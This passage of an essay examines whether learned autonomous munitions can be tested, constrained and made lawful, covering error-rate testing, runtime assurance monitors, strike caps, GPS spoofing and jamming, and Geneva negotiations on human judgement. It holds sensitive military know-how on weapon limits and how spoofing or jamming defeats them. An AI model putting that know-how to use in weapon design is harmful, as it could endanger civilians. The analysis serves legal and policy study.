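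Such a plan would not work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. If the weapon changed its weights after every search, each version would need at least 299 new test vehicles to support a claim about a 1% rate, more than the 200 it examines in a search. Munitions in a batch that learned separately would also become different models. This helps explain why Lundgren and Wood doubt that such weapons could pass the required tests. It would be safer to collect pictures during missions, retrain the model at a base and send out the new version only after it has passed.

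Armies will find even that testing slow. If the enemy repaints his howitzers, the munition may fail to detect them during a month of tests. But keeping the old weights doesn't keep the earlier test results valid, because the enemy's vehicles no longer look like those in the trials. The state therefore has to test again even though it hasn't changed the weapon, which a rule that applies only to modifications would not require.

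## Can monitoring and hard limits contain a weapon nobody can fully predict?

Even thorough tests may be out of date on the day of an attack, because the enemy can repaint its howitzers the night before. Engineers can prepare for this with runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler component restricts what the munition does however badly the network performs. The component can stop the munition from leaving its search area, flying for longer than planned or making more than a set number of strikes, but it doesn't help the network recognise howitzers.

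### How a simple component overrules a complicated one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, a complicated, unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks a few stated quantities, such as position and speed. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, continuously computes how it would bring the aircraft to safety. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is about to break a limit, a switch transfers control to the backup.

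The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the munition is flying at 40 metres per second straight towards the edge of its search area. Banked at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of

40² / (9.8 × tan 30°) ≈ 280 metres

so it needs about 280 metres to turn away. If its estimated position may be wrong by 100 metres, and the monitor takes half a second to react (another 20 metres), the backup must take over at least 400 metres from the edge. Nothing in this calculation depends on the network, which could be issuing random commands.

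Even the backup can be difficult to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that step with checks during operation. Before an aircraft obeys a command from its main controller, a monitor predicts where the command would take it and whether the backup's planned manoeuvre would still be safe from there. If not, the aircraft follows the last manoeuvre that passed the check. The paper proves that this design is safe if the predictions of the aircraft's motion are right. In a case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16s occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

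### What happened in flight

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, works in a similar way, except that the unverified controller is usually the pilot. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive.

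The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s it had credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Each of those jets was seconds from hitting the ground, so the rescues are good evidence that the backup manoeuvre works. But they don't tell us how often it fails, and terrain, unlike an enemy, doesn't move or try to deceive the monitor.

Tests with learned controllers are more recent. In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a jet with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could have taken over, but DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. A munition wouldn't have a safety pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that VISTA doesn't integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

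*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flight tests of an automatic filter on the same aircraft. The filter relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside a limit and falls to zero at the limit. In a simple version, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If h is the distance from the munition to the edge of its area and α is 0.1 per second, the munition may approach the edge at up to 100 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, but at only 20 metres per second from 200 metres away. It can stay within this limit without slowing down by turning until it flies almost parallel to the edge. The VISTA filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

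Those tests corrected a human pilot's commands. The filter should treat a network's commands the same way, but a network might find dangerous combinations that no test pilot tried. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) used a learned controller, with a filter that limited how far and how fast it could move the control surfaces. The combined system recovered well from loss of control, but it was tested on a computer model of an F-18.

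All of this evidence is about safe flight, so it is much stronger support for the claim that the munition will stay inside its area than for the claim that it will strike the right vehicle.

### Measuring a position and recognising a surrender

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the munition is about to break it. Some limits depend on quantities the munition can measure directly or count, such as minutes since launch. Others depend on what is in the picture, such as whether the scene is unfamiliar or a soldier is surrendering.

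*Science of Safe AI* gives "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" as an example of an explicit constraint, and "bad things do not happen" as an abstract one. It adds that runtime monitoring is limited because the right answers aren't available while the system is operating. The munition can use a clock to check whether an hour has passed, but it has no way to confirm on board that the vehicle below is a howitzer.

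Monitors of measurable quantities can also check a command's later effects. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a command would leave a vehicle able to finish its mission, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A munition could use a similar check to turn back while it still has enough fuel to reach a safe place to crash.

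Monitors that assess the picture perform less well. In 2023 Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many detectors of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, even good detectors rated an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one only about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two kinds were very different, the best detectors did so more than 90% of the time. The cranes in the howitzer example are the harder case because they resemble familiar images.

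Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for recognising surrender in combat. By the earlier formula, the monitor would have to recognise 299 test surrenders without a miss to rule out a 1% miss rate. Testers would probably have to use actors, who may not behave like frightened or wounded soldiers. The enemy could drape white sheets over working howitzers. This trick would protect the guns if the monitor always held fire when it detected a white sheet, but a monitor that didn't would sometimes ignore a real surrender.

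Adding a second recogniser helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it caught 80% of the howitzer model's mistakes, the average number of wrong strikes would fall from 1.9 to about 0.4. But, as with an ensemble, both networks may mistake the same crane for a howitzer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated systems can share design faults, especially when they include learned components. It favours combining different algorithms or sensors.

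It builds on Perception Simplex, which checks a car's learned obstacle detector against a simpler algorithm that uses laser measurements. This check suits a car, which needs to brake for anything solid in its path, but the munition has to identify the object. A laser could rule out a family car by measuring its length, but some buses are about as long as a howitzer with its barrel.

### The munition with a cap of two

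The number of strikes is easier to control. Each munition can strike only once, so the simplest way to enforce a cap of two is to launch only two munitions. A commander may want to launch more to search faster, or because the enemy will shoot some down. The munitions would then need a shared count, or an order in which they receive permission to strike. A separate counter in each munition wouldn't enforce the cap, because twelve munitions limited to one strike each can still make twelve strikes.

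With a working cap, at most two strikes can be wrong, even if the classifier mistakes everything for a howitzer. The table below applies the earlier error rates to munitions assumed to meet the 200 vehicles in random order and stop after two strikes. The second row is also based on the assumption that mistakes are independent.

| Situation | Wrong strikes without a cap | Wrong strikes with a cap of two | Howitzers struck with the cap |
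|---|---|---|---|
| 10 howitzers, test figures hold | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| The howitzers left yesterday | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Desert, 5% false alarms | 9.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Civilian vehicles have made ruts in fresh snow | 38 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The cap prevents the largest number of wrong strikes when the model is far worse than its test results suggest, which is also when the planner's forecast is least reliable. It prevents far fewer when the howitzers have left.

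The planner can also estimate the worst possible harm without knowing the error rate. If no single strike could kill more than four civilians, two strikes could kill at most eight. The figure of four has to come from people who have watched the area, and it must include bystanders as well as passengers. If a single bus with 40 passengers drives in and nobody is near it, the maximum rises to 44, with 40 killed by the strike on the bus and four by the other strike.

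These figures depend on the cap working. The counter should run on separate hardware, and the recognition software should be able to fire the warhead only through it. The counter must also keep its count through a restart. Engineers can test or prove all this far more easily than they can prove anything about how the software classifies pictures of buses.

### What a cap does not settle

A strike on a crowded bus may be unlawful even if it is the munition's only strike. If the planner should have expected the munition to attack buses, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate, whether or not its number of strikes is capped. A weapon that strikes two vehicles at random has limited effects, but nobody can direct it at a military objective.

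A cap also doesn't improve the balance between civilian harm and military advantage. In the usual area, it reduces expected civilian deaths from 3.2 to about 0.6 and howitzers struck from 9.5 to 1.7, so there is still about one death for every three howitzers. After the fresh snow, it reduces expected deaths from about 26 to about 1.3 and howitzers destroyed from 3.8 to 0.2, which is roughly seven deaths per howitzer with or without the cap. If that is excessive for a large attack, it is probably excessive for a small one too.

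The planner therefore still needs to know something about the classifier, unless everything within the munition's reach is a lawful target. On the plain that holds only enemy tanks, the area limit is most of what keeps the attack lawful, and the error rate matters little. In a valley full of civilian traffic, the cap limits the damage from a bad forecast, but the planner still needs a forecast.

### How the Geneva limits match the legal duties

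The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS covered nearly all of these limits, including the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously. Under the text, states should also make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

| Limit | What the weapon must detect | Legal duty it supports | Under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
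| Types of target | What an object is | Directing the attack | Still depends on the classifier |
| Duration | Time since launch | Limiting effects; relying on a current forecast | Works |
| Area | Its own position | Limiting effects | May fail if position signals are false |
| Number of engagements | Strikes already made | Limiting effects; estimating harm | Works if the count doesn't need a radio link |
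| Deactivation by a person | A radio command | Cancelling or suspending the attack | Fails if the link is lost |
| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Time, fuel or a lost link | Limiting effects | Works if the trigger is on board |

The "and/or" matters because a timer can't replace a radio command. If children board a truck ten minutes after launch, a munition with a one-hour timer will keep searching for another 50 minutes. The timer limits how long the danger lasts, but it doesn't fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend the attack. A state could include only a timer and still follow the Geneva wording, so its reviewers would have to ask separately how anyone could stop the attack.

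Most of these limits weren't new. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises an earlier report under which states should limit target types, duration and the scope of operations. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control in the new draft.

It is unclear how much of the December wording survived. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told states on 8 September that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and includes relevant measures. Four days earlier, Turkey had said for the record that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. A munition with a set area, a time limit and a cap could fit that description. Russia wanted each state to decide its own forms and methods of control.

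According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also lost its references to design and development. That could weaken these limits, since a commander can choose a small search area on the day of an attack but can't add a tamper-proof counter. Legal review should still catch a weapon that lacks a counter where one matters. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the November conference didn't commit states to binding rules, so the limits remain voluntary for now.

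### Lost links, jamming and speed

Armies want weapons that can find their own targets partly because enemies jam the radio links between weapons and their operators. A deactivation command is least likely to get through when those links are jammed. Engineers can instead design the weapon to strike only if it has received a signal renewing its permission within the past minute, but then the enemy can disarm it by jamming that signal.

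A compromise is to let the munition continue for a limited time after it loses contact. The planner can base that time on the age of the intelligence. Suppose the legal review allows strikes only within an hour of a person seeing the artillery position. If an observer saw it 20 minutes before launch, the munition must stop striking 40 minutes after launch, even if it still has contact. Nobody can cancel the attack while contact is lost, but the limit keeps that period short enough to consider in advance.

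Interference with position signals is a different problem because the monitor may not detect it. If false GPS signals shift the munition's estimated position by two kilometres, the monitor will keep it inside an area two kilometres from the right one. The munition can check GPS against its own motion sensors, but their errors build up over time. If they drift by 10 metres a minute, the earlier allowance of 100 metres runs out after ten minutes without a reliable position fix. The munition should then stop striking. It can't rely on reaching a safe crash site, so it may have to disarm its warhead and come down wherever it is.

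Speed limits what any fallback can do. Suppose the munition dives vertically at 100 metres per second and can pull out at five times the force of gravity. The pull-out takes

100² / (5 × 9.8) ≈ 200 metres

and a half-second delay adds 50, so the munition can no longer avoid the ground once it is below about 250 metres, or 2.5 seconds from impact. It might still disarm its warhead, which would spare most people nearby. An onboard monitor could react within those seconds, but a person watching by video link probably couldn't. A ship's missile interceptor may have only seconds for the whole engagement, so its designers have to rely more on limits set beforehand, such as the direction and minimum speed of the objects it may engage.

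### What the limits cost a commander

Some limits make a weapon much less useful. If every aim point must be at least 300 metres inside a search area two kilometres square, the munition may strike in only

1.4² / 2² ≈ 49%

of the area. A cap of two destroys 1.7 howitzers on average, which is little help to an army that has to silence ten before it can cross a river. On a ship, a cap of two could leave the crew defenceless against a third missile. The designers of Auto GCAS accepted a similar trade-off. They ranked avoiding a crash below not harming the pilot and not getting in the way of the mission, because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

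To attack the howitzers, the commander could release the munitions two at a time and have someone check the footage after each pair. The Geneva wording seems to allow this, since it limits only the engagements a weapon undertakes autonomously. If the first two strikes hit cranes, the commander can stop, whereas an uncapped batch might go on to hit nineteen. But releasing them in pairs is slower, and the enemy may move his remaining howitzers after the first explosion. It also requires a working link and someone with time to check the footage.

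If the commander renews the permission five times without checking, the effective cap is twelve. Reviewers should therefore decide what a person must check before each renewal, who may change the limits in the field, and whether the weapon records those changes.

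## Could research make a learned weapon lawful without human judgement?

A commander who renews a munition's permission after every two strikes is still deciding whether the attack should continue. If his only role is to catch the machine's mistakes, a munition that never misidentified anything and never broke its limits would leave him nothing to do. But if the law gives him a duty that only a person can perform, he would still have to perform it, however accurate the munition was.

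### Who has to judge, and when

The strictest view is that a person must judge every use of lethal force. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement. In his view, no state or soldier may let a machine start using lethal force unless people have determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

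Others think a person need only judge the attack before activating the weapon. Turkey's reading of the Geneva text, recorded in the United Nations transcript, fits this view because it allows autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The ICRC takes a similar but stricter position. It told the Geneva group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but "requires humans to control the weapon's effects" in the circumstances of a specific attack.

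A third view is that only the outcome matters. Israel said in the United Nations debate that the text should focus on the legal outcome "rather than on specific decision-making processes", and that the law doesn't require a human determination. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College concluded in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons would be "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

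These positions overlap. Israel accepted that control and human judgement "are needed", but thought people could exercise them through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, also says people can exercise control during development, but wants them to keep it at every later stage too. The states that spoke were arguing about when people must judge and what they must be able to do afterwards, and none proposed leaving people out altogether.

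### Why a person might be necessary

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS stated that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Hardly anyone disputes this, but it doesn't follow that a person must make every judgement himself. An employer can fulfil the legal duty to pay the right wages by using payroll software, as long as the amounts are right. But a judge who signs whatever verdict a program prints hasn't fulfilled the duty to decide the case, even if the verdict is correct. Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker's duty is more like the employer's or the judge's.

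Asaro thinks the decision to use lethal force resembles a judge's decision. Applying distinction or proportionality means interpreting a principle for a particular case, which he regards as a human task rather than a calculation that people do only for now. He also relies on the human rights to life and due process, arguing that even when a machine kills the right person, nobody has considered that person's case.

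Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach a similar conclusion from administrative law in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). An official with the power to grant exemptions may not refuse every application unread, even if refusing most of them would be sensible, because the law gave him discretion to use case by case. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an army has similar power over the civilians in its path and must keep using its discretion as the attack proceeds. An autonomous weapon does not do this, because it applies a decision that somebody fixed in advance.

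Suppose a planner decides at noon that destroying a howitzer is worth one expected civilian death, because it covers a bridge his army must cross at dusk. At two o'clock, headquarters cancels the crossing. The planner would call off the attack if he reconsidered, but the munition, working without error, continues to apply his noon decision.

The crew of a long-range missile may also act on a judgement that is an hour or two old, yet nobody thinks all such missiles are unlawful. The argument from discretion therefore seems to depend on how far ahead people decide and how many decisions they settle at once. It is a good argument against sending munitions to search a large area all afternoon, but a weaker one against a weapon that finishes its attack in a minute.

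PACE says that proportionality decisions rest on "values and interpretations of the particular situation", not on numbers, and concludes that at least a minimum of human control is indispensable.

The ICRC (2026) also objects on ethical grounds to the "loss of human control and judgement in decisions over life and death". One way ethics might enter the law is through the Martens clause, an old treaty provision under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people where no specific rule covers them. The December text included a version of the clause, and Pakistan cited it in September as a reason not to confine the text to targeting rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone could make a weapon unlawful.

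### Why the result might be enough

Schmitt and Thurnher argued that the existing rules govern these weapons. Some would be unlawful by nature, and others only when an army used them in the wrong place. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I supports this reading, since it describes an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack without specifying who made the decisions. But Schmitt and Thurnher expected machines to need human help in weighing lives. They thought people could set conservative values for acceptable harm beforehand and adjust them as the battle changed, so their position is closer to Turkey's than their opposition to a ban might suggest.

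Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, was also conditionally open to autonomous weapons in a 2014 article. The machine would have to perceive the relevant facts at least as well as a person could in the place where the army used it. To weigh proportionality, it would need constant updates about military plans, because the value of a target depends on them. The people who design, program and launch it would remain bound by the law. These updates would deal with the cancelled crossing, but only because somebody at headquarters had sent the munition an update that the howitzers no longer mattered much.

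Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, argued that robots could behave "more ethically than human soldiers" because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves and don't get angry or frightened. He pointed to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller add that critics often compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier rather than with real soldiers, who are tired, biased and under fire.

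This comparison has consequences that people who insist on a human decision need to face. The howitzer munition makes 1.9 wrong strikes on average among 190 other vehicles. Suppose a drone crew that looks at every target wrongly attacks 3% of them:

0.03 × 190 = 5.7

If everything else is equal, insisting on the crew means accepting about four more wrong strikes. The duty to choose the means that minimises civilian harm might then favour the munition. (The figure for the crew is invented, and a crew working with a good model might do better than either alone.)

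Even when a person must approve each target, they may also exercise very little judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) discusses Lavender, a system that reportedly recommended people for Israel to attack in Gaza. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, and the system's reported error rate was 10%. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 recommendations in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. If these reports are right, officers formally approved every target but properly assessed very few. Israel's military disputes this account and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

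Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, which is one advantage that error rates don't measure. A munition with a perfect classifier will attack whatever kind of target its owner specifies.

A more basic problem with caring only about results is that the law doesn't judge attacks by hindsight. A gunner who fires blindly into a town and happens to hit only a tank has still broken the law. The law must therefore judge an attack by its expected results, and somebody has to hold that expectation. Article 57 also refers to "deciding to launch" an attack, which implies that a person makes that decision. This supports requiring human judgement before launch, but not necessarily before every strike.

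### What a flawless weapon would settle

We can test whether an objection is about error by asking whether the objector would withdraw it if the error rate fell to zero. Anthropic, an AI company, had a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling frontier AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. Better research could answer that objection completely. He also said that the oversight needed to protect civilians and troops didn't exist, which reliability alone wouldn't fix.

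The ICRC's argument that using an opaque weapon amounts to "blind firing" is mostly about whether users can foresee what it will do, so good enough evidence could answer it too. A perfect classifier would also help a planner who has to judge an attack before activating the weapon, because he would no longer have to allow for it mistaking cranes for howitzers. But he would still have to decide whether destroying the howitzers was worth the deaths of the people next to them.

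Asaro's argument would be unaffected. He could accept that the munition makes no mistakes and still object that nobody had considered whether the people it killed should die. Lieblich and Benvenisti's would be nearly unaffected, since the machine made no error in the case of the cancelled crossing. If a future system could reconsider its orders when circumstances changed, part of their objection would lose its force. They could reply that the army had then handed its discretion to the system instead of fixing it in advance.

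Even supporters of the outcome view would have trouble with proportionality, because measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answers. In an experiment published in 2020, Daniel Statman and colleagues asked military and academic experts about hypothetical attacks and found that the experts disagreed substantially over how much civilian harm was acceptable. Testers could check whether a machine agreed with most experts or was more consistent than they were, but neither test would show that the machine was right where the experts disagreed.

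### The Geneva wording

The December 2025 text stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law. "Context-appropriate" meant that the amount of judgement and control could vary. The measures it listed included a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations".

The United States had disliked this wording for some time. In 2025 it called the phrase a new term that the law of war doesn't require, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will. In Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it leaves flexible so that the level can differ between weapons and missions. In March 2026, as Varella reports, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good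 faith human judgement and care". Pakistan later explained that wording of that kind describes how a commander behaves but leaves out his capacity to act, since he could take every care over a munition that he had no means of stopping.

By September, the drafts had moved context into a separate paragraph and changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new word order because the old one could suggest continuous human control. Pakistan preferred the old order because it feared that "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". In reply to similar concerns, the United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful.

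A more important dispute was over the words "provided they determine". Under the chair's draft, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. Norway objected that this suggested a judgement before activation would always be enough. Norway said it can be enough, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 sometimes requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, and it wanted them to remain able to act on that later judgement. Israel wanted to delete the requirement to determine this.

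The adopted report kept the phrase "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told states the following week that the report required both elements to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Italy added that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Human Rights Watch said the reference to ethical considerations had been removed, and Panama regretted the removal of some practical guidance on applying human judgement. The United States praised the paragraphs on the human element as "critical advances in our collective thinking".

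Before the adoption, Turkey recorded its understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This understanding doesn't bind anyone else, but much of it is uncontroversial. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC also said that constant direct control wasn't necessary, and the ICRC agreed that control over effects was not a new standard, because it believes existing law already requires it. The remaining disagreement is about whether people must be able to intervene once the weapon is in the air.

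States may settle this question in the next two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries at the November conference wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations wouldn't accept a mandate to "negotiate" one.

A rule requiring human judgement would also increase the need for research. As Pakistan pointed out in the United Nations debate on the word "predictable", people can make that judgement only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do.

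### A ship under missile attack

Defence against missiles at sea is probably where research could come closest to removing human judgement. An anti-ship missile that flies five metres above the water stays below the horizon until late. For a radar 20 metres up, the usual approximation for how far away it first becomes visible is

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres

At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 31 seconds. If four arrive together at that speed, a person considering them one at a time would have less than eight seconds for each. Singapore used air defence as its example of why people can't be expected to intervene throughout a weapon's operation.

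The legal judgement is unusually simple here. A missile is a military objective by nature and is among the ICRC's examples of lower-risk targets. It carries nobody, so Asaro's duty, which concerns lethal force, may hardly apply. On the open sea, there may be no civilians within reach of the interceptor or its debris. The advantage of saving the ship and its crew is obvious and won't change in the next half-minute.

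That leaves the risk of mistaken identity, which research can do a lot to reduce. An airliner far from land usually cruises at about 10 kilometres, so an altitude limit excludes it. Low-flying friendly jets are harder to exclude, but a learned classifier that could reliably tell them from missiles would remove much of the remaining risk. Testers could measure how often it misclassifies jets, helicopters and decoys, and the captain could restrict it to targets in one sector and above a minimum speed.

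The captain would still have to decide when to switch it on. In a 1996 naval exercise, the automatic gun of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The gun followed fixed rules rather than a learned model, but a better classifier would not have excused the officer from checking that the aircraft was out of range.

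Software could perhaps make that check too, by switching the system on whenever a missile appeared and the sector was clear. The last human judgement would then be made by whoever wrote the standing orders allowing this. They would have to foresee every place the ship might sail, including a crowded strait with fishing boats behind the target. That seems achievable for a patrol in a known stretch of open water.

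### A town with mixed traffic

Suppose an army sends munitions over a town to find 12 enemy supply trucks among the buses, vans and private cars. The munitions have a perfect classifier, so they recognise all 12 trucks and never mistake anything else for one. Wrong strikes, in the sense used so far, fall to zero.

One of the trucks is parked beside a queue outside a bakery. Ten experienced officers see the same picture and intelligence, and four of them would strike. A model trained on their answers would give such cases a score of 0.4, much as the earlier one gave every bus 0.6. But here the officers disagree about how much the truck is worth, even though they have all the facts. With a threshold of 0.5, the munition would never strike a truck in that position, and with a threshold of 0.3 it always would. The person who chose the threshold would have decided what happens at every bakery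 in the town without having seen any of them.

The army could avoid this case by making the munitions hold fire whenever they detect a civilian within lethal range. Suppose that leaves eight trucks. If there is one chance in twenty that a family of four is behind the wall next to each truck, where no camera can detect them, the eight strikes would kill

8 × 0.05 × 4 = 1.6

civilians on average. Whether that is excessive depends on how much the enemy needs what the trucks are carrying, which could change after launch.

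Better research would still save lives in the town by preventing strikes on buses, improving estimates of the blast's reach and letting the munitions detect a crowd forming. But it wouldn't produce the judgement the law requires, and a judgement made at launch would go out of date much faster than the captain's. The Lieber Institute article makes the same contrast in explaining that, under American policy, a system that defends against drones may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a complicated urban area.

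Norway's suggestion of requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements would work well in the town if each engagement needed its own authorisation. Twelve trucks would require at most twelve decisions, and a munition that circles for an hour can usually wait two minutes for each decision, whereas the ship's interceptor cannot. If the enemy jams the link, the munitions should hold their fire. The army may lose the chance to hit some of the trucks, but unlike the ship's crew, it will probably survive the delay.
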